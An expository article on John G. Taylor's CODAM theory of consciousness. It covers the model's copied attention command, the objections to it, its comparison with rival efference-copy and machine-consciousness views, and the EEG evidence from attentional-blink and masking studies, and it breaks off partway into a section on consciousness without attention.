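# John G. Taylor's CODAM theory of consciousness: objections, evidence and comparison with attention schema theory

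## What does CODAM say consciousness is?

CODAM, short for COrollary Discharge of Attention Movement, is a neural network model of consciousness by the British physicist John G. Taylor (1931–2012). Taylor treated attention as a control system, much like those that engineers build to steer machines. In his model, the brain copies its command to move attention and stores the copy for a fraction of a second. He held that this copy is the sense of being the one who has an experience.

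Taylor began in 1956 as a theoretical physicist and worked on black holes, quantum gravity and string theory. In 1990 he set up the Centre for Neural Networks at King's College London, which he directed for the rest of his life (Cutsuridis and Hussain, 2013, *In Memory of John G Taylor*). He introduced CODAM in 1999 and 2000 and kept developing it until he died. His book *Solving the Mind-Body Problem by the CODAM Neural Model of Consciousness?* came out in 2013. CODAM's modules stand for large brain networks rather than single neurons, because Taylor wanted to describe how information flows between those networks.

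### Attention and the copied command

In CODAM, attention is the selection of some signals in the brain for stronger processing at the expense of others. Suppose someone is looking for a red cup on a table that also holds plates, a blue cup and a red napkin. The brain strengthens the signals for the red cup and weakens those for the other objects, which psychologists call distracters. According to Taylor's *Towards a Control Theory of Attention* (2006), brain imaging distinguishes two groups of regions involved in this process. One group carries the signals being selected, and the other, in the parietal and prefrontal cortex, does the selecting. Selection can be started by a goal, such as finding the red cup, or by a striking event, such as a fire alarm.

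Taylor started from attention because he thought people become aware only of what they attend to, which other researchers dispute. He also accepted that attention can shift without any awareness. Attention alone therefore could not be consciousness, so he looked inside the system that controls attention for another component that might be.

The component Taylor picked comes from the study of movement. People move their eyes about twice a second, and every movement sweeps the image across the retina, yet the world looks still. Sommer and Wurtz (2008), in *Brain Circuits for the Internal Monitoring of Movements*, compare this with a security guard who moves a camera with a joystick and sees the whole picture jump across the monitor. The visual system avoids this problem because it receives a copy of each command sent to the eye muscles, called a corollary discharge or an efference copy.

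The terms "efference copy" and "corollary discharge" both date from 1950. The German researchers von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950), in *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, drew the idea from an experiment on a fly whose head they had turned upside down and fixed in place with wax. The fly walked in circles, although in the dark it moved more or less normally (Vallortigara, 2021, *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*). Fukutomi and Carlson (2020), in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, explain the circling. When the scene slides to the right, a fly turns right to keep its view steady. A normal fly that chooses to turn left also makes the scene slide right, but a copy of its command reaches the visual centre and cancels the visual signal, so no correcting turn follows. With the head upside down, the same left turn makes the scene slide left. The copy now adds to the visual signal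 instead of cancelling it, so the fly keeps turning left, in circles. The American neurobiologist Roger Sperry independently made similar observations on fish whose eyes he had surgically inverted, and he coined the term "corollary discharge".

A copied command can also stand in for feedback that has not arrived. In one experiment that Sommer and Wurtz review, two targets flashed in succession, and a monkey then had to look in complete darkness at where each had appeared, in order. To aim the second eye movement, the monkey's brain needed to know where the first had landed, but it had no visual information about this. The researchers silenced a relay in the thalamus that passes copies of eye-movement commands to the frontal cortex. Simple eye movements stayed as fast and accurate as before, but the monkeys' adjustment of the second movement to small variations in the first fell from 97 to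 39 per cent of the full correction. Control engineers give the name "forward model" to a component that uses a command to predict its result before feedback arrives.

Taylor applied this idea about eye movements to attention. The command he had in mind changes which signals the brain strengthens. It does not go to a muscle, since a person can shift attention from the red napkin to the red cup while the eyes stay still. The monkey and fly experiments are good evidence that brains copy commands for movement, but they do not directly test whether brains copy commands for attention.

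### From the goal to working memory

The simplest controller is what engineers call ballistic. It sends a command and does nothing more, as a gunner cannot steer a shell once it has left the barrel. Taylor wrote down a ballistic model of attention in 2006, which in simplified notation runs:

τ dG/dt = −G + bias

τ dC/dt = −C + G

τ dR/dt = −R + wC + w′CI

Here G is the activity of the goals module, C is the activity of the attention controller, and R is the activity of the visual areas that represent the objects on the table. I is the input from the eyes, τ sets how fast each module responds, and w and w′ are connection strengths. Each line describes activity that fades unless something drives it. The goal drives the controller, which drives the visual areas in two ways. The term wC adds activity whatever the input, while w′CI multiplies the input, so it boosts the cup's signal only if there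 is a cup to see. Neuroscientists had not agreed which one the brain uses, and Taylor kept both.

In these equations the controller receives no feedback, so it cannot detect when it has strengthened the red napkin by mistake. Taylor designed CODAM to go beyond this ballistic control. *The full codam model* (Taylor, 2013) lists the additions as a predictor (or forward model), an error corrector and a working memory.

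In *CODAM*, Taylor (2007) describes the full architecture. Signals from the table enter at the input module and pass through a series of visual modules to the object map, which stores learned patterns for cups, plates and napkins. The goals module, in the prefrontal cortex, holds the instruction to find the red cup and biases the attention controller towards it. Taylor calls this controller the inverse model controller, or IMC. It is "inverse" because it works backwards from a desired result to the command that would produce it. The command goes to the object map and strengthens the cup's pattern.

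At the same time, a copy of the command goes to a buffer, a module that holds a signal briefly so that other modules can use it. The copy arrives almost at once, before the cup's pattern has built up. The copy helps the cup's pattern enter working memory and keeps the napkin's pattern out. The monitor module also compares the copy with the goal. If the two do not match, the monitor sends an error signal to the controller, which strengthens or redirects its command.

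Working memory is the last stage. A pattern enters it only if its activity passes a threshold, and is then available for report and further thought. Engineers would recognise this module as a state estimator, the part of a controller that keeps track of what the machine is doing. State estimators in engineering usually cover the whole machine, but Taylor stressed that CODAM's covers only the attended part of the scene, such as the cup but not the rest of the table.

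He wrote the monitor's activity as a sum of two differences:

monitor = |goal − copy| + |goal − working memory|

The copy arrives first, so the monitor compares the goal with the copy until working memory has content, then compares the goal with that content. In the 2006 equations the copy equals the command, so the early comparison can reveal a command that doesn't match the goal. Only the later comparison can reveal that the object on the table is really a red bowl. The 2006 equations as printed feed the monitor's output into the visual areas, but Taylor writes in both the 2006 and 2007 papers that it goes to the attention controller.

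The 2007 paper has a similar but more important inconsistency about where the copy is held. The caption to Taylor's diagram puts it in the monitor, which it describes as a buffer for the copied command. The text puts it in a "forward" module, which the caption never mentions, and the diagram he published in 2006 had a separate short-term buffer. According to the text, the forward module also receives signals from the visual areas, so a copy held there would share its buffer with information about the cup. A separate buffer would avoid this, which matters because Taylor wanted to say that the copy carries no content at all.

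### The owner and the content

So far CODAM is a theory of attention. It becomes a theory of consciousness when Taylor divides experience into two components, content and owner. Content is what an experience is of, such as the red of the cup, the smell of a rose, or something in a daydream. The owner is the "some one" who has the experience. Taylor also called it the inner self or, following philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, the pre-reflective self. It is different from the self that people describe when they list their traits or recognise their face in a mirror. People can be wrong about those things, for example if somebody has tampered with the mirror. But if a man says he is in pain, it makes no sense to ask whether he is sure that he is the one in pain. Taylor took this point from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker and treated the impossibility of such a mistake as the distinguishing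 feature of ownership.

He admitted that many cognitive scientists did not accept the division, and said that it needed an experimental test.

CODAM assigns each component of consciousness a place and a time. Ownership is the copied command while it is held in its buffer. Content arises when the selected pattern reaches working memory, together with matching activity in lower visual areas that fills in details such as the exact shade of red. Taylor linked ownership to brain activity between about 180 and 250 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, and content to activity about 100 milliseconds later. In the search for the cup, this means that for about a tenth of a second there is an owner to whom the cup is about to appear, and then that owner sees a red cup.

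Taylor's description of the owner as "content-free" fits reasonably well with the fact that nobody notices a moment of bare selfhood before seeing a cup. The copy belongs to a high level of processing and contains no information about colours or edges, so there is nothing in it for a person to notice or describe. He thought that in ordinary life each component needs the other, because content that nobody experienced would not be content, and an owner without content would have no world to experience. He allowed one exception, the "pure consciousness" that some meditators report, in which he supposed that the owner experiences only itself.

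Taylor also used this ordering to explain memory. In *On the neurodynamics of the creation of consciousness*, Taylor (2007) suggested that the hippocampus, which the brain needs for storing events, records the two signals in the order in which they occur. To remember seeing the cup yesterday, the brain would have to retrieve the ownership signal and then the cup. On this view, the stored owner distinguishes remembering an event from knowing a fact, such as which cupboard the cups go in. Taylor left for later study how the bare owner acquires a particular person's history and character.

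### What the copy is for

Taylor rejected the view that consciousness is epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects on behaviour. He also rejected the opposite extreme, that the brain can do very little without consciousness. He argued that the copy gets the selected pattern into working memory faster and reduces errors by catching a wrong command early and keeping distracters out. Since the copy is also the owner, these are the functions of consciousness. He thought them important enough for evolution to favour, because an animal that waited for content to form unaided would be too slow to escape a fast predator.

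Taylor expected critics to object that he had built these functions into the model in order to find them there. He replied that he had only borrowed standard devices from control engineering, and that evolution could be expected to have produced the same ones. This is a fair reason to look for a copied attention command in the brain, but it is not evidence that one exists, since many devices that engineers find useful never evolved.

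Taylor also responded to the physiologist Benjamin Libet's experiments, which many people read as showing that consciousness comes too late to do anything. Libet's subjects moved when they felt like it. Electrical activity in the frontal cortex began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the subjects became aware of moving only about 350 milliseconds after the activity began. Taylor answered that a similar delay separates the appearance of a visual stimulus from awareness of it, and nobody finds that mysterious. He argued that the movement started from a goal set up earlier by the experimenter's instructions, and that awareness arose while the subjects carried it out. This answer addresses the delay but limits the role of consciousness, which in CODAM helps attention reach its target quickly and accurately but does not choose the target.

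### Two claims in one

The hard problem of consciousness is the question of why any physical or computational process is accompanied by experience. Explaining how the brain selects, stores and reports something like a red cup is a different problem, because it requires only a mechanism.

Taylor meant CODAM to address both questions, so his central claim has two parts. The first, about the brain, is that when attention moves, a copy of the command goes to a buffer and stays there until the selected content arrives. The second, about experience, is that this stored copy is the sense of ownership. Neuroscientists could confirm the first part and still wonder why a stored command should feel like anything. But if the brain makes no such copy, the sense of ownership must be something else.

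## Does a copied attention signal explain experience?

Suppose engineers build a robot to look for a red cup and give it every part of CODAM, including the stored copy of each attention command. It finds the cup faster and with fewer mistakes than a robot without the copy. Control engineering can explain both improvements without assuming that the robot feels anything. Taylor describes the brain as having the same parts, so his theory seems to leave open why a person looking for the cup also has an experience.

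This is the hard-problem objection, which applies to every theory that explains consciousness by a mechanism. The philosopher David Chalmers contrasted the hard problem with the "easy" one of explaining abilities such as focusing attention. Gamez (2008) notes in *Progress in machine consciousness* that the easy problem is still difficult, but that scientists have some idea of how to solve it. Taylor built his theory from attention, which falls under the easy problem.

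Gamez describes a real robot similar to the imaginary one, Cicerobot, which guides visitors around the archaeological museum at Agrigento. When Cicerobot moves, it sends a copy of its motor command to a 3D simulation of the museum, which predicts the next camera image. The robot then compares the prediction with the real image and corrects the simulation. Its builders linked this comparison to real experience. A reviewer in *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (2008), by Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, saw no reason to call the "conscious perception loop" in the robot's diagram anything more than a perception loop. CODAM copies commands for moving attention rather than the body. But if a copied motor command gives no reason to think that a robot feels anything, Taylor needs to explain why a copied attention command would.

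### Taylor's identity claim

In *An Attention-Based Control Model of Consciousness (CODAM)* (2002), Taylor answered that the copied command is itself the owner of an experience, or the pre-reflective self, during its brief stay in the buffer. He called this a stronger claim than saying that the copy generates the self, since generation would involve further, unknown steps.

Lightning is an electrical discharge, so it would be a mistake to ask how the discharge produces the lightning. If Taylor is right that the stored copy is the sense of ownership, asking how the copy produces that sense is the same mistake. The robot in the example would then have a sense of ownership too, at least if its circuits physically held such a copy.

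Taylor seems to have accepted something like this. In a 2007 book chapter he argued that CODAM would produce consciousness only in hardware, not as software. The argument has some appeal, because a simulation often lacks what it simulates. Gamez notes that a computer can model the price of gold without containing any gold. But the reviewer of Taylor's chapter for Aleksander and colleagues found his version "too brief to persuade anyone". Even if it were persuasive, it wouldn't apply to a robot whose copy of the attention signal is in a physical circuit.

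A claim of identity also needs support. People accept that lightning is an electrical discharge because the discharge accounts for the flash, the thunder and the damage to tall buildings. Taylor offered two supports for his claim, immunity to error and meditators' reports, and said that the identity still had to account for many more features of experience.

Taylor's later wording is less firm. In 2007 he called the copy the "basis" of ownership and wrote that it had "created" consciousness. Taken literally, these words bring back the unknown steps that the identity was meant to remove. But the same paper also places ownership in the copy itself, so he may have been writing loosely. He also assumed there, without argument, that brain activity accounts for every aspect of inner experience, and CODAM gives readers who doubt this no reason to accept it.

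The hard-problem objection is that CODAM fails to explain why the copy is felt, but the copy could be felt even if nobody could explain why. Gamez similarly argues that engineers might create the conditions for consciousness in a machine without understanding its causes. Taylor's identity claim could therefore still be true, and the remaining question is whether his two supports give any reason to believe it.

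### Being wrong about who is in pain

Taylor thought CODAM could explain why a person in pain cannot be mistaken about who is in pain. While the copy of the attention signal is in its buffer, it keeps every pattern except the one selected by the attention controller out of working memory. This lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds, until the selected pattern arrives, and the brain then suppresses the copy. The pattern that arrives is always the one the copy signaled, so Taylor concluded that this owner signal could give the owner immunity to error.

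However, this mechanism prevents errors about *what* someone experiences, by keeping the napkin out of working memory when the controller has selected the cup. The philosophical point is about *who* has the experience. Another person's pain could not enter the man's working memory even without a copied command, because his brain receives only its own signals.

The immunity also has a simpler explanation. The man judges that he is in pain without first working out whose pain it is, so he can't identify the wrong person. This would be true of any creature that can think "I am in pain", whether or not its brain copies attention commands.

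The mechanism is also too weak to explain why the mistake Shoemaker described makes no sense at all. Noise or injury could make a gate in the brain leak, so a gate can only make the mistake rare.

Research on psychosis does link copied commands to the sense of self. Vallortigara recounts Irwin Feinberg's proposal, which later researchers developed, that faulty efference copies cause some symptoms of schizophrenia. If the brain fails to register that it produced its own inner speech, the patient may hear a stranger's voice. The patient is then wrong about who produced the voice but not about who is hearing it, so the faulty copy disrupts the sense of authorship and leaves intact the kind of ownership Taylor describes.

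The sense of owning one's body can also fail. Seth (2009), in *Explanatory Correlates of Consciousness*, mentions somatoparaphrenia, a syndrome in which people deny that parts of the left side of their body belong to them. They are still the ones having the experience. So evidence about the sense of owning an arm or an action is not automatically evidence about the owner in CODAM.

### Consciousness without content

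Taylor also drew support from meditators who report "pure consciousness", a state in which they are aware but not aware of anything. He proposed that this state is the ordinary pre-reflective self lasting longer than usual. On this view, everyone has it for a moment whenever attention moves, possibly without knowing it, and meditators spend years learning to prolong it.

In CODAM, a meditator reaches the state by setting up a goal in the frontal cortex to have no content. Attention then turns to its own movement, using the copied command as its object, while the brain blocks all sensory input. Older theories in which the mind observed itself ran into a regress, because each observer seemed to need another to observe it. Taylor thought the copy avoided this by letting attention split, so that one part could attend to a copy of itself.

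Taylor's account of meditation is ingenious, and if meditators' reports are accurate, they suggest that consciousness can occur without ordinary content. That would be a problem for theories that equate consciousness with content, but it would not show that what remains is a copied attention command. Taylor cited brain imaging that showed active prefrontal regions and suppressed activity towards the back of the brain, but any theory on which meditators concentrate hard and ignore their surroundings would predict the same.

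The reports do not clearly describe an owner, either. Seth says that deep meditative states may entirely lack a first-person perspective, by which he means the sense of looking out at the world from a particular point, usually behind the eyes. Taylor's pre-reflective self is more basic than that, so both views can be true. But a state without the usual point of view is odd evidence for a self, and one could equally describe it as awareness with no owner.

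CODAM also has some trouble explaining how meditators can report pure consciousness at all. People can report what has reached working memory, but nothing reaches it during this state, so the reports would have to come from memory afterwards. Taylor suggested that the hippocampus stores the ownership signal, but as the first half of a pair, followed by content. He would need to add that the brain can store and retrieve the signal without the content.

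He also allowed that activity in areas for emotion and memory might affect the experience of entering or leaving the state. This is plausible, but it means that a meditator's report of some content, such as bliss, doesn't count against the theory, which makes meditators' reports less useful as a test of it.

The copy normally speeds up the search for a target and keeps distracters from being confused with it, but a meditator with no target needs neither. Taylor conceded that staying in this state for long would be counterproductive, and quoted the Zen monk Hakuin, who mocked its practitioners for "sitting like bumps on a log". But if ownership continues when the copy has stopped doing its normal job, that job cannot be what makes the copy a feeling. Something else about the signal would have to explain it, and Taylor did not say what.

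### An identity or a correlation?

Suppose experimenters found the copied command whenever people had a sense of ownership, and never otherwise. This correlation would not show whether the copy is the sense of ownership, whether it causes it, or whether some third process produces both.

Seth proposed a standard for consciousness science in general that is also useful for assessing CODAM. He argued that correlations can constrain explanations but cannot supply them, and he asked researchers to look for "explanatory correlates", neural processes that also account for basic properties of experience. These properties include the unity of each conscious scene despite its many parts, its first-person perspective, the influence of emotion and mood, and experiences of intention and agency.

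CODAM meets some of this standard. Taylor's account of why there seems to be one self and not several is that tasks compete in the attention controller and only one wins, though he said this needed much more investigation. He did not derive emotion or agency from the copy, although he thought emotional areas might influence the signal. For the first-person perspective, CODAM provides an owner, but a signal without content cannot explain why the owner's viewpoint seems to lie behind the eyes. Seth reports that researchers can shift this viewpoint outside the body with virtual reality and misleading feedback from several senses. A theory needs some model of the body and its position to explain that shift.

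The strongest similarity Taylor offers between the copy and the experience is that both lack content. But the copy must contain information about the target. If the copy were the same for the cup and the napkin, it could not admit one and block the other, and comparing it with the goal would never reveal a wrong command.

Taylor would answer that this information is at too high a level to count as content. He may be right, but he would be assuming a rule about which kinds of information in the brain people experience, and such a rule is a large part of what a theory of consciousness should provide.

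The identity also has an awkward consequence for attention without awareness. A very faint cue can draw a person's attention without the person noticing it. Taylor proposed that the cue reaches the attention controller, which issues a command, but that the cue then loses the competition with the copy and never reaches working memory. The buffer still holds a copy, so if the copy is the owner, the person has a brief moment of bare ownership with nothing to follow it. Taylor could accept this and say that nobody reports the moment because it contains nothing to report, but a person who had no such moment would report the same thing.

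The identity could still be true. Immunity to error and pure consciousness are compatible with it, but they give little reason to prefer it to a correlation.

### Vallortigara's criticism

The neuroscientist Giorgio Vallortigara criticised Taylor in 2021 while proposing a rival theory that also uses efference copies. In Vallortigara's theory, sensing something is a small bodily response to a stimulus, and the brain makes a copy of that response. When a moving finger meets an object, the copy of the finger's movement cancels the copy of the bodily response, so the person perceives an object but hardly notices a feeling in the finger. When a moving object hits a still finger, nothing cancels the copy of the bodily response, and the person feels something happening to them.

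Vallortigara objected that Taylor wrongly attaches the properties of experience to the copied attention command rather than to the sensation. In the example of the moving finger, the sense that this touch is mine would refer to the finger's movement, or to attention to that movement, when it should refer to the touch.

Taylor's partial reply is that in CODAM the qualities of the touch, such as its sharpness or warmth, come from content in working memory and the sensory areas, while the copy supplies only the owner. But then the connection between owner and content needs explaining. They are separate signals that occur at different times, and Taylor stressed that the copy is not bound to content in the way that attention binds the features of an object. Yet he also said that people experience no distance between themselves and what they perceive. The copy helps the touch get into working memory,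 but this causal connection does not explain why the touch, once there, belongs to someone.

Vallortigara also argued that CODAM would leave passive touch unfelt. When an object hits a still finger, he reasoned, the brain issues no command to move attention, so there should be no sensation. He conceded that this inference is "probably unfair", because attention has other sources besides movement. He was right to concede this, since CODAM has always allowed striking events to capture attention. A sudden knock on the finger would do so, and the controller would then issue a command, which the brain would copy. The objection remains only for touches too slight to attract attention, such as the pressure of a chair that one has been sitting on for an hour. Whether people feel these before they attend to them is part of the wider dispute about consciousness without attention, which Vallortigara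 also raised against Taylor.

His own theory also faces the hard problem. He complained that accounts based on efference copies leave unclear how the copy gives rise to feeling, but he proposes only that the copy marks the sensory signal as the body's own act. Engineers could build a robot that responds to knocks, copies its responses and cancels some of the copies when it moves. The same question would apply to that robot as to the robot with the cup.

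### The view from machine consciousness

Researchers who try to build or model conscious machines have a practical interest in whether CODAM is enough for consciousness. The most direct assessment is the review of Taylor's chapter in the collection by Aleksander and colleagues. Each chapter had one unnamed reviewer, so the nine contributors may not all share the criticisms.

The reviewer asked why correct anticipation should give anyone a sense of ownership. People experience unexpected things as their own, too. Someone who expects a cup and finds a bowl still feels that the sight of the bowl is theirs. This is a good objection if ownership depends on predicting the content correctly. Taylor can avoid it by saying that ownership depends only on the copied command, which exists whether or not the prediction is right. But then anticipation no longer helps to explain ownership, and the identity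 loses part of its appeal.

The reviewer also wondered why a complex thermostat could not implement CODAM, which is a version of the hard-problem objection aimed at CODAM itself. A heating system could monitor fifty rooms, give priority to signals from one of them, copy the command that sets this priority, and use the copy to keep readings from the other rooms out of its short-term store. It would then have a rudimentary form of everything Taylor thought necessary. One can accept that the system has a faint sense of self, or say that it lacks something. Gamez notes that Chalmers was willing to consider simple conscious states even in ordinary thermostats, but most people will want to know what is missing. The reviewer asked the same question and still thought the model "a very good place to start".

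Other researchers tied consciousness closely to attention without relying on the stored copy that Taylor considered essential, though their proposals are not criticisms of him. According to Gamez, Igor Aleksander listed attention as one of five mechanisms that are minimally necessary for consciousness, along with depicting the world, imagination, planning and emotion. CODAM would be incomplete by that list. Pentti Haikonen held that a perception becomes conscious when a system's different modules cooperate and focus on the same thing.

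In a review that does not discuss CODAM, Gamez distinguishes machines with an architecture that someone has linked to consciousness from machines that really have experiences. He warns that simulating such an architecture may not be enough to produce experience. A working CODAM robot would clearly belong to the first group, but only Taylor's identity claim would place it in the second.

In *The rise of machine consciousness* (2013), the computer scientist James Reggia reviewed models of machine consciousness and sorted them into five groups. *An affective computational model for machine consciousness* (2017) lists these as global workspace, information integration, internal self-models, higher-level representation and attention mechanisms. This puts theories like Taylor's among the main approaches but does not endorse them. *Humanoid Cognitive Robots That Learn by Imitating* (2018) cites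 Reggia's review for the conclusion that nobody has produced a convincing example of a conscious machine.

Such models can be treated more modestly as a search for computational correlates of consciousness, meaning kinds of information processing that occur when processing is conscious and are absent when it is not. The copied attention command is a reasonable candidate, but it would have to be absent from unconscious processing, and candidates tend to fail this test. For example, an isolated piece of lamprey spinal cord can produce coordinated activity across many connected circuits, yet few people would call it conscious, so widespread activity alone cannot be the correlate. The test is particularly difficult for CODAM because Taylor himself used the copy to explain how attention can move towards a cue that never becomes conscious. He could say that bare ownership is present even then,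 but only by assuming the identity between the copy and experience that the correlate was supposed to support.

Discussion of CODAM by name in 2025 and 2026 is hard to find, but the broader idea is still around. *Sharing the World* (2025) discusses corollary discharge as a possible source of experience and credits the suggestion to Nicholas Humphrey, with a reference to Vallortigara. In *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness*, Cortese and Kawato (2024) do not include CODAM among the four main theories they name, although their own model also uses pairs of forward and inverse models. They complain that most major theories do not properly explain what consciousness is for. CODAM does rather well on that point, since Taylor said what the copy does, how it does it and roughly where in the brain. But the robot with the cup has a copy that does the same job, and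 knowing what that job is does not settle whether the robot feels anything.

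## Has the copied attention signal been found, and could a test refute it?

CODAM cannot be true if the copied attention signal does not exist. In his 2013 book, Taylor admitted that the theory's basic problem over the previous decade had been a lack of clear experimental evidence for this signal. He thought one experiment had given some initial evidence, but he called it "only the first sighting" and wanted more data.

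Most of Taylor's evidence came from electroencephalography (EEG), which records small voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers present a stimulus many times and average the recordings, which removes most unrelated activity and leaves a series of peaks. The N2 is a negative peak about 180 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. The P3 is a positive peak, usually 300 to 600 milliseconds after it. Taylor linked part of the N2 to the copied command and the P3 to content reaching working memory.

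Researchers calculate the N2pc by subtracting the N2 over one side of the brain from the N2 over the other, which cancels out any activity that is equal on both sides. Each half of the visual cortex mainly receives signals from the opposite side of the scene, so when a person attends to a cup on the left, the N2 is larger over the right half. Taylor was certain that the N2pc shows where attention is going. He was less sure about the rest of the N2, which may include feedback unrelated to attention, and he did not know how much of it was related to ownership.

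### The attentional blink

According to the article *Visual attention*, people can almost always spot one letter in a rapid stream, even when each item appears for only 10 milliseconds, with 90 milliseconds before the next. With two targets, they usually report the first but often miss the second if it appears 200 to 600 milliseconds later. This failure, the attentional blink, is worst at a delay of about 300 milliseconds. It is useful for studying consciousness because people see the second target on some trials and miss it on others, although the stimuli are the same.

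CODAM explains the attentional blink as a side effect of protecting the first target. Suppose the targets are the letters K and R in a stream of digits. While K is entering working memory, it inhibits the attention controller and any rival in working memory. The controller then can't strengthen R properly, and R often fades before the brain has finished processing K.

The experiment that Taylor called the first sighting used this effect. Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Stanislas Dehaene published it in 2005, and Dehaene (2026) still presents it in his lectures. A stream of letter strings contained a first target and then, three or eight strings later, a word such as *cinq*, French for "five". Participants rated how visible the word had been. Their ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, so they tended either to see the word or to miss it. Missed words still produced normal early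 peaks in the EEG. The recordings for seen and missed words diverged at around 270 milliseconds, and several later events occurred only for seen words.

Taylor focused on how the two targets affected each other. When participants saw the word, the first target had a smaller P3. He argued that the copied command for the word had inhibited the first target in working memory. He also noted a reduced N2 for the word, which he attributed to inhibition from the first target.

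The timing is plausible. If the word appears 300 milliseconds after the first target, its copied command should be active about 480 to 550 milliseconds after that target, while the first target's P3 is still under way. But the smaller P3 has other possible explanations. On some trials the brain may have put less effort into the first target and had more left for the word, in which case the smaller P3 was part of the reason participants saw the word. Or the word may have displaced the first target once it reached working memory, without a copied command. These explanations differ over when the P3 should begin to shrink. A fall that began during the word's N2 would be much better evidence for CODAM than a smaller P3 alone.

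The separation at 270 milliseconds also comes slightly later than the 180 to 250 milliseconds Taylor gave for the ownership signal. He could reply that the brain takes longer to select a word from a crowded stream than to select a simple shape. If the copy was the same for seen and missed words, the experiment provides no evidence that the copy affected what participants saw.

### A simulated fall of ten per cent

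Taylor and Nickolaos Fragopanagos tried to reproduce the smaller P3 in a computer model in *Resolving some confusions over attention and consciousness* (2007). They started from a 2005 version of CODAM that already produced an attentional blink, and added a connection through which the buffer for the copied command inhibits rival items in working memory. They ran the model with this inhibition set to 0, 0.5 and 1. With the inhibition set to 1, the first target's P3 fell by about ten per cent.

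The simulation shows that CODAM can produce such a fall, but it is weak evidence that the brain produces it in the same way. The strength of the inhibition could be set freely, so the model could also have fitted a smaller fall, or none. The 2007 simulation also appeared after the experiment whose result it matches, although Taylor wrote that he and his colleagues had proposed this inhibition in 2005, which would make the result less of an afterthought.

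Other models also produce the attentional blink without copying any attention command. In Dehaene's model, items compete to enter a "global workspace" of widely connected neurons, and the item that gets in inhibits the rest. The 2005 CODAM simulation also got some features of the EEG wrong. For example, its early signals were larger than its P3, the reverse of real recordings.

### The path of an attention shift

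Taylor found further support in when different brain areas become active. In *Neural sources of focused attention in visual search* (2000), Hopf, Girelli and colleagues used 148 magnetic sensors to locate the sources of the N2pc in six adults. They found activity in the parietal cortex at 180 to 200 milliseconds, then in the occipital and temporal lobes, towards the back and sides of the brain, at 220 to 240 milliseconds. They concluded that the parietal cortex starts a shift of attention and the visual areas then carry it out.

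Taylor identified the parietal activity with the attention controller and the temporal activity with its copied command, which was "preparing the ground" for the content. But in CODAM the original command also goes to visual areas, where it strengthens the target. A ballistic controller, which makes no copy, would produce the same sequence. The experiment therefore supports the idea that one part of the brain directs attention in another, which many other researchers also held. It does not support the copied command, which was the new part of CODAM.

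He also discussed an experiment in which people searched for an object with an odd shape while another object had an odd colour. When the two were on opposite sides, the N2pc appeared first for the coloured object and then for the target. Taylor thought that the monitor had detected the mistake and redirected attention. He may be right, but the brain could also have detected the mistake from the coloured object's shape, without using a copy of its own attention command.

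### Second targets with no N2pc

One group found no N2pc for the second target at the deepest part of the attentional blink, yet participants still sometimes detected it. If the N2pc were the copied attention signal, they would have seen the target without any sense that the experience was theirs. Taylor suggested that the wider N2 might carry the signal, since activity equal in both hemispheres would cancel out when the N2pc is calculated.

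A simpler explanation is that a few detected targets produced an N2pc, which disappeared when they were averaged with the more numerous missed ones. The experimental design may also be responsible. Schiano Lomoriello, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The Time Course of Attention Engagement*, point out that most such studies showed another item immediately after the second target. They cite a 2017 experiment in which this extra item weakened the N2pc during and outside the blink, while targets with nothing after them produced a normal N2pc.

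Their own work gives Taylor's suggestion some support. They reanalysed recordings from 40 students looking for letters in a stream of digits at the centre of the screen. Central letters engage both halves of the visual cortex, so the researchers looked for a two-sided version of the N2pc by subtracting the response to a final digit from the response to a final letter. In streams with three letters, a small blink occurred when the final letter came 252 milliseconds after the previous one. Accuracy was 86 per cent, compared with 96 per cent at 756 milliseconds. The two-sided signal began no later during the blink, though by one measure its peak was about a third smaller.

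Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues conclude that attention to the final letter is largely preserved during the blink, and that most of the difficulty comes later. A two-sided attention signal therefore exists, as Taylor supposed. But the result fits poorly with his explanation of the blink, in which the first target inhibits the attention controller. Strong inhibition should make the controller's command for the next target weak or late. The conflict is not decisive, because the researchers analysed only trials on which students reported every letter correctly. The signal could have been much weaker when a student missed the final letter, and those trials matter most.

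Other evidence is more favourable to Taylor's explanation. *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* reports a significantly smaller N2 over the back of the head during the blink, based on EEG from 18 participants. However, none of these measurements can separate a command from its copy. Both would occur at nearly the same time, and scalp electrodes pick up a mixture of the two along with the command's effects on visual areas.

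### When the copy occurs without awareness

Taylor and Fragopanagos also discuss experiments by Geoffrey Woodman and Steven Luck on object-substitution masking, in which an object appears briefly with four dots around it. If the dots vanish with the object, people usually see the object, but if the dots stay on the screen, people tend to see only the dots. The unseen object still evokes an N2.

In Taylor and Fragopanagos's simulation, the copied command for the object was almost the same whether or not the dots stayed, and only working memory differed. The object's activity in working memory was twice that of the dots when both vanished together, but lower than that of the dots when the dots stayed. They concluded that the copy is not enough for consciousness, because the copy and the content must each reach the right buffer.

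This explains why people do not see the object, but it conflicts with what Taylor wrote elsewhere. In his other 2007 paper, he said the owner could experience itself without content, as in the "pure consciousness" that some meditators report. In that state, only one of the two buffers is active. If consciousness always requires both, pure consciousness is impossible and the copy alone is not an experience of ownership. Taylor could require both only for consciousness of objects, but then the hidden object would produce the same unreportable moment of ownership as a faint cue that draws attention without being noticed. Masking can't test for such a moment, because people see the dots throughout and already have an ordinary experience with an owner.

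The same problem arises with GY, a man with blindsight, which means he can respond to things in part of his visual field although he says he sees nothing there. Robert Kentridge and his colleagues showed GY an arrow that he could see, followed by a bar in his blind area. The arrow pointed to the correct side 80 per cent of the time. GY correctly identified whether the bar was vertical or horizontal much more often than chance, and the researchers concluded that a person can attend to something without being aware of it.

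Taylor and Fragopanagos replied that GY's brain had issued and copied an attention command, but that the bar had not fully reached working memory. In their view, his answers came either from an automatic route or from a partly active buffer. This explanation is compatible with CODAM, but it again implies an ownership signal that makes no difference to what the person reports experiencing.

### Consciousness without attention

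A clear case of consciousness without attention would be far more damaging, because it would mean Taylor was looking for consciousness in the wrong system. Taylor (2013) recognised this in *Attention versus consciousness*, where he addressed the argument by neuroscientists Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya that people can be conscious of something without attending to it.

Koch and Tsuchiya relied partly on experiments in which participants worked on letters at the centre of a screen while also reporting whether a picture at the edge contained an animal. The second task did not slow them down, which suggested that they saw the animals even though they had little or no attention to spare.

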